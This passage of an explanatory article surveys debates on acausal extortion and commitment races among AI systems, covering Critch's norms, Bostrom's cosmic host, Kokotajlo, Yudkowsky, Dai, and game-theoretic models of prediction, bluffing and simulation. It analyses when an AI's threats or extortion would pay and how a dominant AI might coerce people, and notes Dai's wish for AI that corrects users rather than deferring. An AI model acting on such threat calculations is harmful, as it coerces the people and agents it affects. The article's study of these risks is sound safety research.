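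Wei Dai, who formulated the updateless approach, questioned the example of stealing. When one of his AI coding agents goes wrong, he shuts it down and reclaims its resources. A civilization made up of countless agents serving one central superintelligence might work like this internally and expand by conquest. It might regard stealing as good, or never think of it as a moral question. The norm against stealing would then depend on the fact that humans have different values and cannot replace one another with obedient copies. Critch suggested that if the center constantly interferes with its agents, it makes more sense to treat the whole system as one agent, so reclaiming resources would not be stealing. This reply addresses the example of the coding agents but does not cover expansion by conquest.

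Pressed further, Critch agreed that the norms he describes are what agents would say if all of them were trying to give the same answer. An agent can recognize such a norm without following it. He compared this to communities he had known where everyone knew that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad" and most people were having it anyway. This is a serious limitation for a target of extortion, because a norm against extortion protects the target only if the threatener follows it.

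The argument is also weakest for agents that have no contact with each other. Critch expects norms against stealing to spread because groups that adopt them survive and grow. One reader asked about stealing from causally disconnected civilizations. Critch expected that a better understanding of causation would show they are not a special case. A follow-up question was whether selection pressure would lead civilizations to treat them that way. A threatener does not shrink because it mistreats targets that can never reach it. The norm would have to extend to such cases by habit or by reasoning, and neither is certain.

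### The period in which AI is being built

Norms take time to form, and another commenter on *Acausal normalcy* thought they would have little bearing on the period when people are building advanced AI. In that period, the parties have not settled on terms that all of them have thought through. People are creating systems they do not understand, and they have no way to keep out agents that do not respect boundaries.

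Critch agreed. He had already written that he strongly suspected AI systems would not discover and obey the norms automatically, and that the norms did not solve the risk of human extinction. His view therefore allows that a new AI system might make threats, but he denies that a person who thinks carefully about distant agents will find a powerful reason to obey one of them.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

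The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores a similar idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft written in outline form. His "cosmic host" is the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks one probably exists, because there are several ways it could. The universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilizations, there may be other universes, humanity may be living in a simulation, or there may be a god. Superintelligences built by humans could also join the host.

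Much of the draft supports Critch. Bostrom describes how members of the host could coordinate without contact, each modeling what the others would do and choosing accordingly. He thinks that even members in conflict might favor a common norm, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting. He is also more hopeful than Critch about new AI systems, because a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms require and could be expected to comply if that served its interests.

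Other parts of the draft weaken the case. Bostrom's possible hosts range from a fully unified one to a collection of agents acting at cross-purposes, and only the more unified ones could maintain norms. He also allows that the norms may reflect members' preferences in proportion to their power or resources, in which case they need not protect the weak. He doesn't argue that the norms would forbid extortion. In his account, the host influences people in places it can't reach by making its actions elsewhere, where those people have something at stake, depend on how it expects them to act. It could use this mechanism to penalize them as well as to reward them. He recommends humility and cooperation toward the host partly on prudential grounds, and the same prudence would be a reason to give in to a sufficiently powerful extorter.

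### A single dominant AI

A coalition can restrain an agent only if it can affect something the agent cares about. The worried user on the forum distinguished a future with many advanced AI systems, in which norms might well hold, from one in which a single system dominates. In the second, nobody nearby could refuse to trade with the system or resist it. Critch's reply to this case would have to rely on distant civilizations, which exert influence through what they do where they are.

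Suppose the dominant AI would gain 10 units from a policy of extortion, and cooperation with distant agents is worth 1,000 units to it. The coalition deters it if extorting would reduce its chance of that cooperation by more than one percentage point. An AI that cares only about its own region has nothing to gain from distant cooperation, so the coalition cannot deter it, however large the coalition is. One exception, based on Bostrom's simulation hypothesis, is an AI that thinks its region might be a simulation, since it would have to consider that whoever runs the simulation could act on it directly.

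The same weakness limits what the AI could extort from distant agents. If their reasoning is too loosely connected to the AI's conduct to deter it, the AI's threats would have an equally weak influence on them. People who lived in the AI's region before it existed are in a different position, because it might have detailed records of what they did. If the AI faces no coalition, the norm does little to protect them, and they would have to rely on the obstacles Yudkowsky described, chiefly that they could not tell a sincere threat from a bluff.

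## The view that the problem returns with advanced AI

In a comment under Arnold's post, Wei Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that extortion between humans and AI systems probably does not work. But he worried about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not its goals match theirs, because Yudkowsky's argument would then no longer apply.

Alice did better by bluffing because Bob could not tell a bluff from a sincere threat. Suppose instead that both are AI systems and Bob can read her program. If half of all targets would pay a sincere threatener and none would pay a bluffer, a sincere threat still earns her $250 on average, but a bluff now earns nothing, so she no longer has a reason to bluff. Whether any target would pay is a separate question that depends on how each side came to have its policy.

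Dai thinks that a full understanding depends on philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from a superintelligence. He therefore wants AI systems whose competence in philosophy keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them. He added that he would direct people toward the subject itself only if he expected them to contribute positively.

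### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) is the best-known account of how capable agents could go wrong. It describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether their present options result from someone's earlier wrongdoing. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers use. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

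Suppose two of these agents have to divide $10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. The race develops as follows:

1. If one agent binds itself to demanding $9 and the other learns of this, the other does best to settle for $1.
2. The other agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to bind itself before it learns anything.
3. Both agents are in this position, so each gains by committing before it has found out what the other has done.
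4. If both bind themselves to $9 in ignorance of each other, both get nothing.

Who moves first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they live. An agent can live much later than its counterpart and still move first if it fixes its policy before working out what the counterpart will do, and the counterpart works out that policy before choosing its own. The race can therefore take place between agents who have no contact.

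Adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once. An agent with unlimited reasoning power could work out all the consequences beforehand. A real agent must decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs, and the longer it thinks, the more of their commitments it may discover and yield to. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be strongest in acausal bargaining, because other agents are modeling the agent's thoughts and it cannot bluff. Each agent does better by committing early, even though they would all do better if they all learned more first.

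### Two ideas of bullying

An agent that understood this might commit itself only to defense. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about commitment races and then alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

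Even a small difference between the systems' standards can matter. Suppose two systems are dividing 10 units, and the first can use at most 6 while the second can use all 10. The first system favors the split that maximizes the product of their shares, which gives each 5. The second favors the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it can use, 62.5%, so the first gets 3.75 and the second 6.25. If each demands what its own standard allows, the demands add up to 11.25. Each then regards the other as a bully and carries out its punishment, although neither meant to take advantage of the other and each would have preferred the other's standard to a lasting conflict.

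One objection is that advanced AI systems would foresee the danger of rushing into commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early pushes them to do so before they are as wise as they will later become. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that software, unlike people, can bind itself by changing its own code, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. They may also lack the reputational motives that restrain people, especially if they do not expect to meet many powerful agents who would exploit weakness. And humans do make brutal threats where no authority exists to stop them.

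In 2019 Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was big, but he wrote that it might matter more than giving AI systems the right values. If a well-intentioned system gets into fights with many others, the outcome could be worse than if its makers had given it some trivial goal. In a note from September 2020, he called the problem one of the most important things to think about.

Commenters doubted both the mechanism and its importance. One pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side observes it, and an agent can choose not to look. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to model the other agent blocks influence in only one direction, because the other agent can still model the one that refuses. Another commenter argued that raw power will always matter more than bargaining skill, because a target will concede no more than avoiding the harm is worth to it, and a threatener much stronger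 than its target has little need for the target's cooperation. This seems right for neighbors but is less convincing for agents without contact, because a threatener could harm something the target cares about within the threatener's own region, even if it would be weak in a direct fight.

### Yudkowsky's answer to an unfair demand

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they face an agent that appears committed. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He regards $5 each as fair, so if a proposer insisted on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would then average just under $6 × 5/6 = $5, which is less than it would get by asking for $5. Committing earlier would not help the proposer, because his response depends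 on the size of the demand.

*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post that quotes a longer version of the rule, gives a reason for refusing only some of the time. The proposer may have made an honest mistake, especially in a situation more complicated than this game, so the responder should not try to destroy everything the proposer hoped to gain. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in his reply that he is not locked into warfare with agents that ask for $6 instead of $5.

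The rule makes the outcome in Kokotajlo's example much less bad. Suppose the system that favors the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution proposes to take 6.25 units and leave 3.75. The other system thinks 5 each is fair, so it accepts with a probability just below 80%. On average, the proposer gets about 5 units and the responder about 3. They waste about a fifth of the total, while the two systems committed to punishing each other would have lost all of it or more.

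The rule costs the responder more than it costs a greedy proposer. If the proposer demands $9, the responder accepts just under 56% of the time. The proposer still averages almost $5, but the responder averages only about $0.56. A proposer that chooses its demand by what it expects to earn has a slight reason to ask for $5 instead, which may be enough to deter the higher demand. A proposer that bound itself to $9 before considering how anyone would respond has no reason to change. If the responder accepted only 40% of the time, the proposer's average would fall to $3.60, but the responder's would fall to $0.40.

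Yudkowsky had a more general reason for doubting that whoever commits first must get $9. He invented timeless decision theory because he didn't believe that two rational agents who knew each other well had to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommended the same suspicion of the claim about committing first.

### What nobody can yet generalize

Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory, or that it would look like Yudkowsky's. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others working on it seemed stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one.

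A fair split is easier to define in the $10 ultimatum game than between two AI systems with different goals. Equal division is an obvious standard when two players split money that both value in the same way. The AI systems would have to agree on what they are dividing, what each part is worth to each of them, and what would happen if they failed to agree. Without a shared standard, neither can tell whether a demand is unfair or how much to lower its probability of accepting. Dai thought the actual solution might be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as possible, or a messy mixture of racing and cooperation.

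Yudkowsky agreed that there was "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He had described properties that a solution should have, which rule out some naive proposals, but did not claim to have derived one. This matters for the skeptical case because he gives a specific reason why people are safe, whereas for advanced AI he offers a well-founded expectation that rational agents would find something better than a race.

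Kokotajlo accepted much of that expectation. He thought that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations gracefully, but he was not confident that people would build such agents. An expert asked today for an account of rationality would offer CDT, EDT or the standard game-theoretic advice to choose the best response to the other players' actions, and agents that follow any of these can get caught in a race.

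He suggested some defenses that do not require a new decision theory. An AI system could have a firm constraint against being exploited and revise its process for recognizing exploitation as it learned. It could keep reasoning about bargaining in general while postponing detailed thought about what hostile agents might have committed to. It could also learn from human history, in which people with different ideas of fairness have often found ways to get along.

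Such defenses would also change the incentives of potential threateners. By Baumann's figures, committing to a threat is worthwhile only if more than a third of targets give in. If most agents resist, a threatener loses resources and may provoke the others to unite against it. Kokotajlo concluded that agents would tend to move away from pure consequentialism, and that few would start out as pure consequentialists unless someone built them that way.

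Another participant doubted that a constraint against exploitation would be enough. The would-be exploiters may have reasoned that they too would lose bargaining power by compromising, and may have committed just as firmly not to. A target that never gives in would then deny them any gain but could still suffer the harm. Kokotajlo agreed, adding that if enough agents had already made such commitments, resistance could do more harm than good. Both thought AI designers could leave the choice of a bargaining strategy to more capable systems, but the other participant first wanted safeguards to limit the damage from failed bargaining, whatever strategies the agents had chosen.

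Dai also questioned whether AI systems would be better than people at resisting threats. People often give in to bluffs, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. If AI systems learn from humans or defer to them, they might inherit the same weaknesses and face threats unlike any in human experience. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He thought AI systems would also create and enforce norms, though he remained worried enough to make the problem one of his main priorities. Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep the people they exploit alive and reasonably content, while a sufficiently powerful exploiter could demand complete control. This objection is mainly about how much is at stake and does not make successful threats more likely.

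*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is a more confident attempt, where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. It argues that an agent that has bound itself completely, like a rock that no argument can move, has no power in acausal trade, even though it might seem able to demand anything. Either the agent is too stupid to take part, or something more intelligent made a commitment and then created it, in which case others would deal with the creator. This removes one extreme case but doesn't explain the creator's own commitments. In April 2025 the post's author added a note saying that the argument has a potentially fatal flaw.

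### Why some researchers study extortion

Much of the research on extortion is motivated by concerns that do not depend on acausal threats. One is Baumann's concern with large-scale suffering, which he and others call s-risks. A threatener could cause such suffering deliberately by carrying out a threat against something that compassionate people value. *Factors of extortion scenarios* is almost entirely about agents who can communicate, and so are most of the precautions he proposes. For instance, potential targets could form alliances or hold their wealth in forms that a threatener cannot use, such as knowledge. He also thinks it helps if people disapprove of extortion itself and not only of particular threats, because this protects those with unusual values whom others might not otherwise defend.

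He discusses acausal reasoning separately, under decision theory, and part of that discussion favors the skeptics. An agent may believe that its decision to extort makes similar agents more likely to extort it. On the earlier averages, a gain of $250 for the threatener and a loss of $5,500 for the target, Alice would do better to abstain if her decision to extort raised her chance of being extorted by more than about 4.5 percentage points. An agent confident that it will always be the threatener would not have this reason to abstain, although it might still have the updateless one.

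The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization concerned with the same kind of suffering, has worked on both ordinary and acausal interactions. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It draws on international relations, game theory, behavioral economics and machine learning, and much of it concerns credible commitments and bargaining between systems that can interact directly.

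The agenda includes acausal reasoning among its foundational questions. Clifton argues that agents who take account of noncausal links could gain or lose a great deal through vast numbers of distant agents, so ensuring that AI systems handle decision theory correctly may be even more important than giving them the right goals.

Very weak links between agents' decisions can matter to an agent with enough partners, as a game devised by the writer Douglas Hofstadter shows. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, between cooperating, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and adding $5 to their own. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if nobody does, each gets $5. Suppose one participant's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of the others will cooperate by r. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if 38 × r is greater than 5, so r must be above about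 13%. With 2,000 participants and the same sums, an r of about 0.13% is enough.

The game is about cooperation, and Clifton does not claim that extortion would work as easily. He lists problems that researchers would have to address before anyone could treat acausal trade as a serious possibility, including limits on what simulations can reveal about distant agents. He also notes that a rational agent may hesitate to bind itself if it suspects that its model of the world is incomplete. This hesitation would work against a commitment race, though researchers have no established theory of how much weight an agent should give it.

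Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also warn about threats in *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the research organization Forethought's *Better Futures* series on how the long-term future could go well. They consider it more plausible that a minority that cares about doing good will secure valuable outcomes by trading with everyone else than that everyone will come to share the same values. But they warn that extortion and threats to destroy value could cancel or reverse the gains from this trade. Their concern is with bargaining between groups in one society, so it is a reason to work on ordinary threats and gives no particular support to concerns about acausal ones.

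### Whether decision theory has to come first

In 2026 Dai recalled why the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, had made decision theory an early priority. The concern, he said, was that an AI system with a flawed decision theory might fall prey to an acausal threat or a commitment race, or fail to cooperate with other AI systems. A forum user found this surprising because the institute had expected an early AI system to find and replace its own faulty components, which would presumably include a flawed decision theory.

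Yudkowsky answers that a self-improving agent can arrive at any of several stable decision theories. An agent that starts with CDT ends up with a stranger theory, which he calls Son-of-CDT, rather than FDT. He explained the reasoning in a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen. Suppose an agent with a theory like FDT predicts that a CDT agent would accept one cent out of $10, and adopts a policy of refusing to settle for less than $9.99. When the CDT agent then designs a successor, it sees no causal route by which the design could change a policy the other agent has already adopted, so it builds a successor that also accepts the cent.

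Cohen thought it more than 99% likely that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would produce a good outcome. He argued that if it were the first such system, it could prevent dangerous rivals from appearing. He also doubted that the other agent could tell which later agents count as the CDT agent's successors and deserve such treatment, since so many agents will come into existence after the first CDT agent. Linda Linsefors, another participant, added that a successor might hide its origins. Yudkowsky maintained that Son-of-CDT is a definite type of algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that an opponent could exploit it as easily as the original CDT agent.

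His example involves agents who eventually bargain with each other. It shows that a CDT agent and its successors could do badly in such bargains, but not that they would be vulnerable to acausal extortion. A CDT agent still has no reason to comply with a threatener it can never affect. The threat could work only if the AI system, while correcting other faults, came to accept that noncausal links matter.

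Other participants disagreed about how much AI systems would converge on the same decision theory. One thought that decision theories were more like values than factual beliefs, so greater intelligence would not lead every agent to the same one. Another thought this very unlikely and expected a lot of convergence, perhaps to a few classes of theory, with nearly all actual minds in a single class. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, denied that the purpose of studying decision theory had ever been to ensure that developers build the right theory into AI. He argued that the strange advice CDT and EDT give shows that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, and that clearing up this confusion would help them understand AI systems in general.

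Unlike the others, Dai thinks that the AI system would ideally solve decision theory itself by doing good philosophy, since any theory that people devise may contain a flaw that other agents could exploit. He worries less that it would settle on CDT or its successor than that it would reason its way to a subtly bad answer. For instance, it might simulate another agent for too long before settling its own policy, which would give that agent an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favor. In the division of $10, the agent that spends longer simulating the other ends up with $1.

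In 2012, Yudkowsky argued against leaving such questions to an AI system. He wrote that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, and that people who had one could probably find the answer themselves with relatively little computing power. Dai has argued the opposite. If Yudkowsky is right, people could not confirm that a system had solved the problem correctly, whereas Dai's view implies that a system that reasons well would be more likely than people to solve it.

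Yudkowsky suggested in the 2018 exchange that an early advanced system using CDT might be safe enough for a limited task if it thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, lacked general superintelligence and could not freely modify itself. Such a system would not model distant agents at all, which would postpone the danger for as long as the restrictions held.

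## How accurate prediction must be, and what it costs

An AI system that never thinks about distant agents gives them no leverage over it. A system or person that does think about them is vulnerable only to the extent that each side can predict the other. The target has to predict whether the threatener would carry out the threat, and the threatener has to predict, or find out, whether the target refuses. These two tasks require different degrees of accuracy, though skeptics often treat them as one problem.

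### The target's rule

Complying makes sense for a target only if H(p − q) > D, where H is the harm, p and q are the chances of harm after refusing and after complying, and D is what the target loses by meeting the demand. If H is 1,000,000 and D is 1, any p − q above one in a million is enough.

Let t be the chance that the threatener would punish refusers, and a the chance that it judges correctly whether this target refused. A target who refuses suffers harm with probability t × a, and one who complies suffers it by mistake with probability t × (1 − a). The gap between these probabilities is t × (2a − 1). Unless t is very small, the gap exceeds one in a million even when a is only slightly above one half.

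| Chance that the threat is real (t) | Accuracy the threatener needs (a) |
|---|---|
| Certain | 50.00005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Even 100% is not quite enough |

Arguing only that the threatener would be bad at predicting people therefore does not protect a target who reasons this way. The target's estimate of the probability that the threat is real, t, matters much more. The example also favors the threatener by making the demand trivial, whereas Roko's demand was for all of a person's disposable income. If the demand costs 10,000 and the harm stays at 1,000,000, the gap has to exceed 1%, so a target who puts t at one in a thousand should refuse even a perfect predictor.

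Slight predictive ability can be valuable in other settings too. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take one or neither. She has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and she is right 75% of the time. A follower of CDT reasons that at least one of the boxes has a 50% or greater chance of holding $3, and buys it. The seller earns 25 cents per sale on average. If she were right only 51% of the time, she could put in $2.02 instead of $3 and still earn about a cent per sale.

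People are predictable enough for this to matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human visitors by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer could toss a coin to become unpredictable, but a seller who noticed the coin could empty both boxes. Because the buyer and seller meet, the example shows how little accuracy a predictor may need, but it doesn't show that a predictor could exert influence from afar.

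### The threatener's rule

A threatener has to compare carrying out its threats with bluffing. Let G be its gain when a target complies, K the cost of inflicting the harm, and M the cost of modelling the target well enough to know whether it refused. Let c1 be the chance that the target complies if the threatener would really carry out the threat, and c0 the chance if it is bluffing. Sincere threats earn c1 × G − (1 − c1) × K − M on average. Bluffing earns c0 × G, because a bluffer does not need to find out who refused. Carrying out the threat is better only if

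(c1 − c0) × G > (1 − c1) × K + M.

If the target cannot tell the two kinds of threatener apart, c1 equals c0 and the left side is zero, so carrying out the threat is never worthwhile, however large the gain. The inequality extends the bluffing argument to targets who can partly tell them apart. In Baumann's example, Alice stands to gain $1,000 and pays $500 to press the button. If half of all targets would pay a sincere threatener and modelling is free, pressing is worthwhile only if fewer than a quarter would pay a bluffer.

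The required difference is smaller when the stakes are larger. If the gain is 1,000,000, both costs are 1 and c1 is 10%, the difference has to exceed 1.9 in a million. This supports the commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* who thought a slight effect on compliance might be enough if the threatener valued compliance highly. A target who complies with 10% of sincere threateners and 9.9998% of bluffers would give the threatener a reason to be sincere. Nobody could establish such a difference by observation, because at conventional statistical standards it would take about 350 billion targets facing each kind of threatener.

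The two rules also interact. Suppose a target puts t at one in a thousand and complies because the first rule recommends it. If it would have complied whatever the threatener was disposed to do, the threatener has no reason to be sincere, so the real t is close to zero and the target has complied for nothing. A target that also works through the threatener's rule should expect this and lower t before applying the first rule. Inaccuracy therefore protects the target indirectly, by removing the threatener's reason to be sincere, but only if the threatener calculates and knows how little the target can tell about its disposition.

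### One in 10^24

These rules help in judging a claim, attributed to Nate Soares, that a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below one in 10^24. The account of the exchange is second-hand, and it is unclear which probability he meant.

If it was the difference between c1 and c0, the claim is very strong. With the total costs of 1.9 given above, a difference of one in 10^24 would leave bluffing better for the threatener unless it valued compliance at more than 1.9 × 10^24. But the difference depends partly on the target's reasoning, which a distant threatener cannot adjust.

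The claim is more plausible if it was about the chance of punishment. A calculating threatener has no reason to punish at all once the difference falls below the threshold, and with the same figures, a difference of one in a million would already be small enough. The chance of punishment could then be extremely low, because it would depend on how reliably a capable system acts on its own conclusions. No one would have to show that human expectations are accurate to 24 decimal places.

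That does not entitle a person to the same confidence, because the reasoning might contain a mistake. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the bluffing argument fails, and that if it does, refusing would raise her chance of harm by one in 1,000. Her gap is then one in ten million. If the harm is 1,000,000 and complying would mean a loss of 1, she should still refuse, but she should base that decision on a gap of one in ten million, not one in 10^24. If she thought the argument had a 1% chance of failing, the gap would be one in 100,000. Under the first rule, she should then comply with the same demand, but refuse any that would mean a loss of more than 10. She therefore can't substitute a claim about what a superintelligence can do for her own judgment of the argument.

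### What a model costs

Modelling costs limit sincere threats. In the example with a gain of 1,000,000, c0 cannot fall below zero, so c1 can exceed it by at most ten percentage points. Carrying out the threat is then worthwhile only if modelling the target costs less than about 100,000, a tenth of the gain from its compliance.

A threatener may need few resources to learn what people who lived before it did. If records survive, it can look up who refused instead of predicting it. Harming those people would take more resources, because the threatener would have to reconstruct them from the records unless it could harm something else they cared about. A reconstruction made with fewer resources would resemble the original less closely, which gives the person less reason to regard harm to it as harm to herself. Lowering K this way therefore also lowers H, and a smaller H increases the gap that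 the target's rule requires.

A threatener that does have to predict may not need a detailed simulation. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares describes a predictor called Omicron, which cannot work out what a person will draw on a given occasion but can easily tell whether they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. What someone draws may depend on the wind on their face or their recent train of thought, while their answer to a simple, abstract decision problem may depend on very little. Predicting whether somebody gives in to threats is like predicting their answer to Newcomb's problem.

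A threatener could also use one general theory of how a certain kind of target responds for many targets. The theory might take 1,000,000 units of resources to develop, but if it applied to a billion targets, that would be a thousandth of a unit for each. It would be wrong about many individuals, but by the target's rule that may not matter much, since a threatener known to be sincere could manage with accuracy barely above 50%. The resources needed to simulate people in detail are therefore a weaker objection than they first appear.

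A threatener's ability to model its target with little computation does not help the target understand the threatener. One forum user tried to get around this by imagining a threatener of ordinary intelligence that controls a much more capable AI system. The system would supply a detailed model of the target, and the target would have to understand only an ordinary mind. Other participants answered that people still know nothing about what such a being would want, or whether it exists. A target would also have to model how the being models the target. A human target mainly lacks evidence, which more computing power would not supply.

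The target also has little reason to put much effort into finding out whether the threat is real. It can always comply and lose D, so the information can never be worth more than D. Suppose that the harm is 1,000,000, complying means losing 1, and t is one in a thousand. Without the information, the target complies and loses 1. With it, the target complies only when the threat is real and loses 0.001 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.999, and a careful investigation of a distant mind would use far more resources than it saved. This reasoning takes t as given. If the target's ability to tell would itself make the threatener sincere, the information is worth even less.

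### Proofs instead of simulations

If two agents simulate each other, each simulated agent starts its own simulation, and the process may never end. Critch expects distant agents to rely on short proofs instead, which avoid this regress the way Payor's lemma does. Computer scientists have worked out such proofs for simple programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma.

The simplest program of this kind, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It is fragile. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make the two defect against each other. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, explains why two FairBots cooperate:

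1. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate. Ordinary arithmetic is strong enough to prove this fact about the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ.
4. A proof of φ therefore exists, both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

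*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops programs of this kind that can cooperate without identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the programs need not even share a programming language.

Extortion could take the same form. A target might comply only if it could prove that the threatener would harm it after a refusal and spare it otherwise. If the threatener's program were a short instruction to do exactly that, the proof would be easy. But a program that always refuses is just as easy to predict. When both programs are this simple, prediction takes each side very little computation, so the difficulty of prediction does not determine which one gives way.

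For anything more complicated, the search for a proof may be prohibitively long. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^65 strings of 50 symbols, and a program that tried them one by one would never finish. This supports the objection, raised by the reviewer of Critch's essay, that proof search is intractable. But nobody has to search blindly, and an agent that wants others to understand it can adopt a design that keeps proofs about it short. Critch's 2016 paper extends the results to agents with limited resources. This supports his claim for agents built to be legible, but it does not show that there would be a short proof of what an arbitrary advanced AI system would do to those who refuse. *Math for AI safety* calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

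All of these results also assume that each program can read the other's code. Agents without contact would have to guess which program they were facing, and if the target guessed wrong, a correct proof about the guessed program would not show how the actual one behaves.

A commenter on Critch's essay suggested that simulation may sometimes be worth the resources it takes. Each method probably has diminishing returns, so agents might use both, and a simulator can avoid the regress by replacing the nested simulation with a simple stand-in. Simulation might also influence followers of CDT, who aren't persuaded by arguments about noncausal links. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, and that the agent cares what its real counterpart receives. If the agent might be the copy, its choice may cause the million to be in the box. Taking one box is then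 better under CDT if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is the copy. A threatener might influence a CDT target in the same way, but only if the target had reason to believe that this threatener was running the simulation and would act on the result.

### Games in which simulation has a price

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can pay to simulate another. In their example, an investor with $100,000 could entrust it to a company's AI system. If the system is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the investor and the company split. If the company has told it to steal, the company takes all $150,000. If the investor can't check whether the system is honest, she keeps her money.

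If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system beforehand, the game has a second kind of Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In it, the company orders theft 7% of the time, and the investor simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. She earns $16,250 on average and the company earns $25,000. If she knew the company's choice in advance for free, she would earn $23,250, so the information is worth exactly the $7,000 it costs. The information's value equals its cost in any equilibrium where a player sometimes simulates and sometimes does not.

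She would never check if it cost more than $20,000, although she has five times as much at risk. If it cost only $1,000, she would still check five times out of six, and the company would steal 1% of the time instead of 7%. Cheaper simulation therefore changes the behavior of the player who might be simulated, but does not necessarily make the simulator use it more.

Kovařík and colleagues' model leaves out acausal extortion by a simulator. They assume that a player who has learned what the other will do always chooses its best response, so it never carries out a threat that would then leave it worse off. They acknowledge that this limits their results. They also assume that simulation is perfectly accurate, that only one side can simulate the other, and that the simulated agent cannot tell the simulation from reality.

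Even so, the model shows which player benefits from being able to predict the other. In one of their examples, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1 when neither can simulate the other. If the first can simulate the second for free, there is another equilibrium in which the first gets 1 and the second gets 2, because the second can now commit itself and count on the first to see this and adapt. In Baumann's example, suppose Bob can read Alice's plan and always responds in the way that is best for him. Alice then does best to plan on pressing the button, and Bob pays. If Alice instead reads Bob's plan and does the same, he does best to plan on refusing, and she doesn't press it. Predicting the threatener therefore puts the target at risk. The threatener's ability to predict the target helps the target, unless the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the harm regardless.

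Agents may also behave randomly. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probabilities of the other agent's actions. In its investment game, honesty earns each side $20,000, theft moves $100,000 from the investor to the company, and checking costs $2,000. The company can reduce its rate of honesty to 83.3%, the lowest at which the investor would still trust it after checking. At that rate she makes nothing on average from trusting it, so she cannot recover the cost of checking, and she keeps her money. Simulation helps again if she can trust the company partially. The results also apply to other forms of prediction.

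A threatener could save resources in the same way. Suppose a target can read the exact probability that the threatener will punish a refusal. If punishment would do the target 1,000,000 units of harm and complying would lose it 1 unit, a probability slightly above one in a million is enough to make compliance worthwhile. The threatener would then hardly ever have to punish, although it would still have to spend resources modeling the target. But the target would need to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero. The lower the probability of punishment, the more precisely the target has to read it, and if the target can't read it that precisely, the threatener has no reason to do more than bluff.

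Other models allow both sides to take part. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) studies agents who, before acting, watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation, which may contain a deeper simulation. It proves that this is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the chance of a further simulation acting as the chance of another round. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $15, $10, $1 and $0, a chance of further simulation above about 36% is enough to sustain cooperation between players who stop cooperating after any defection. At 36%, each real decision involves slightly more than half a simulation on average.

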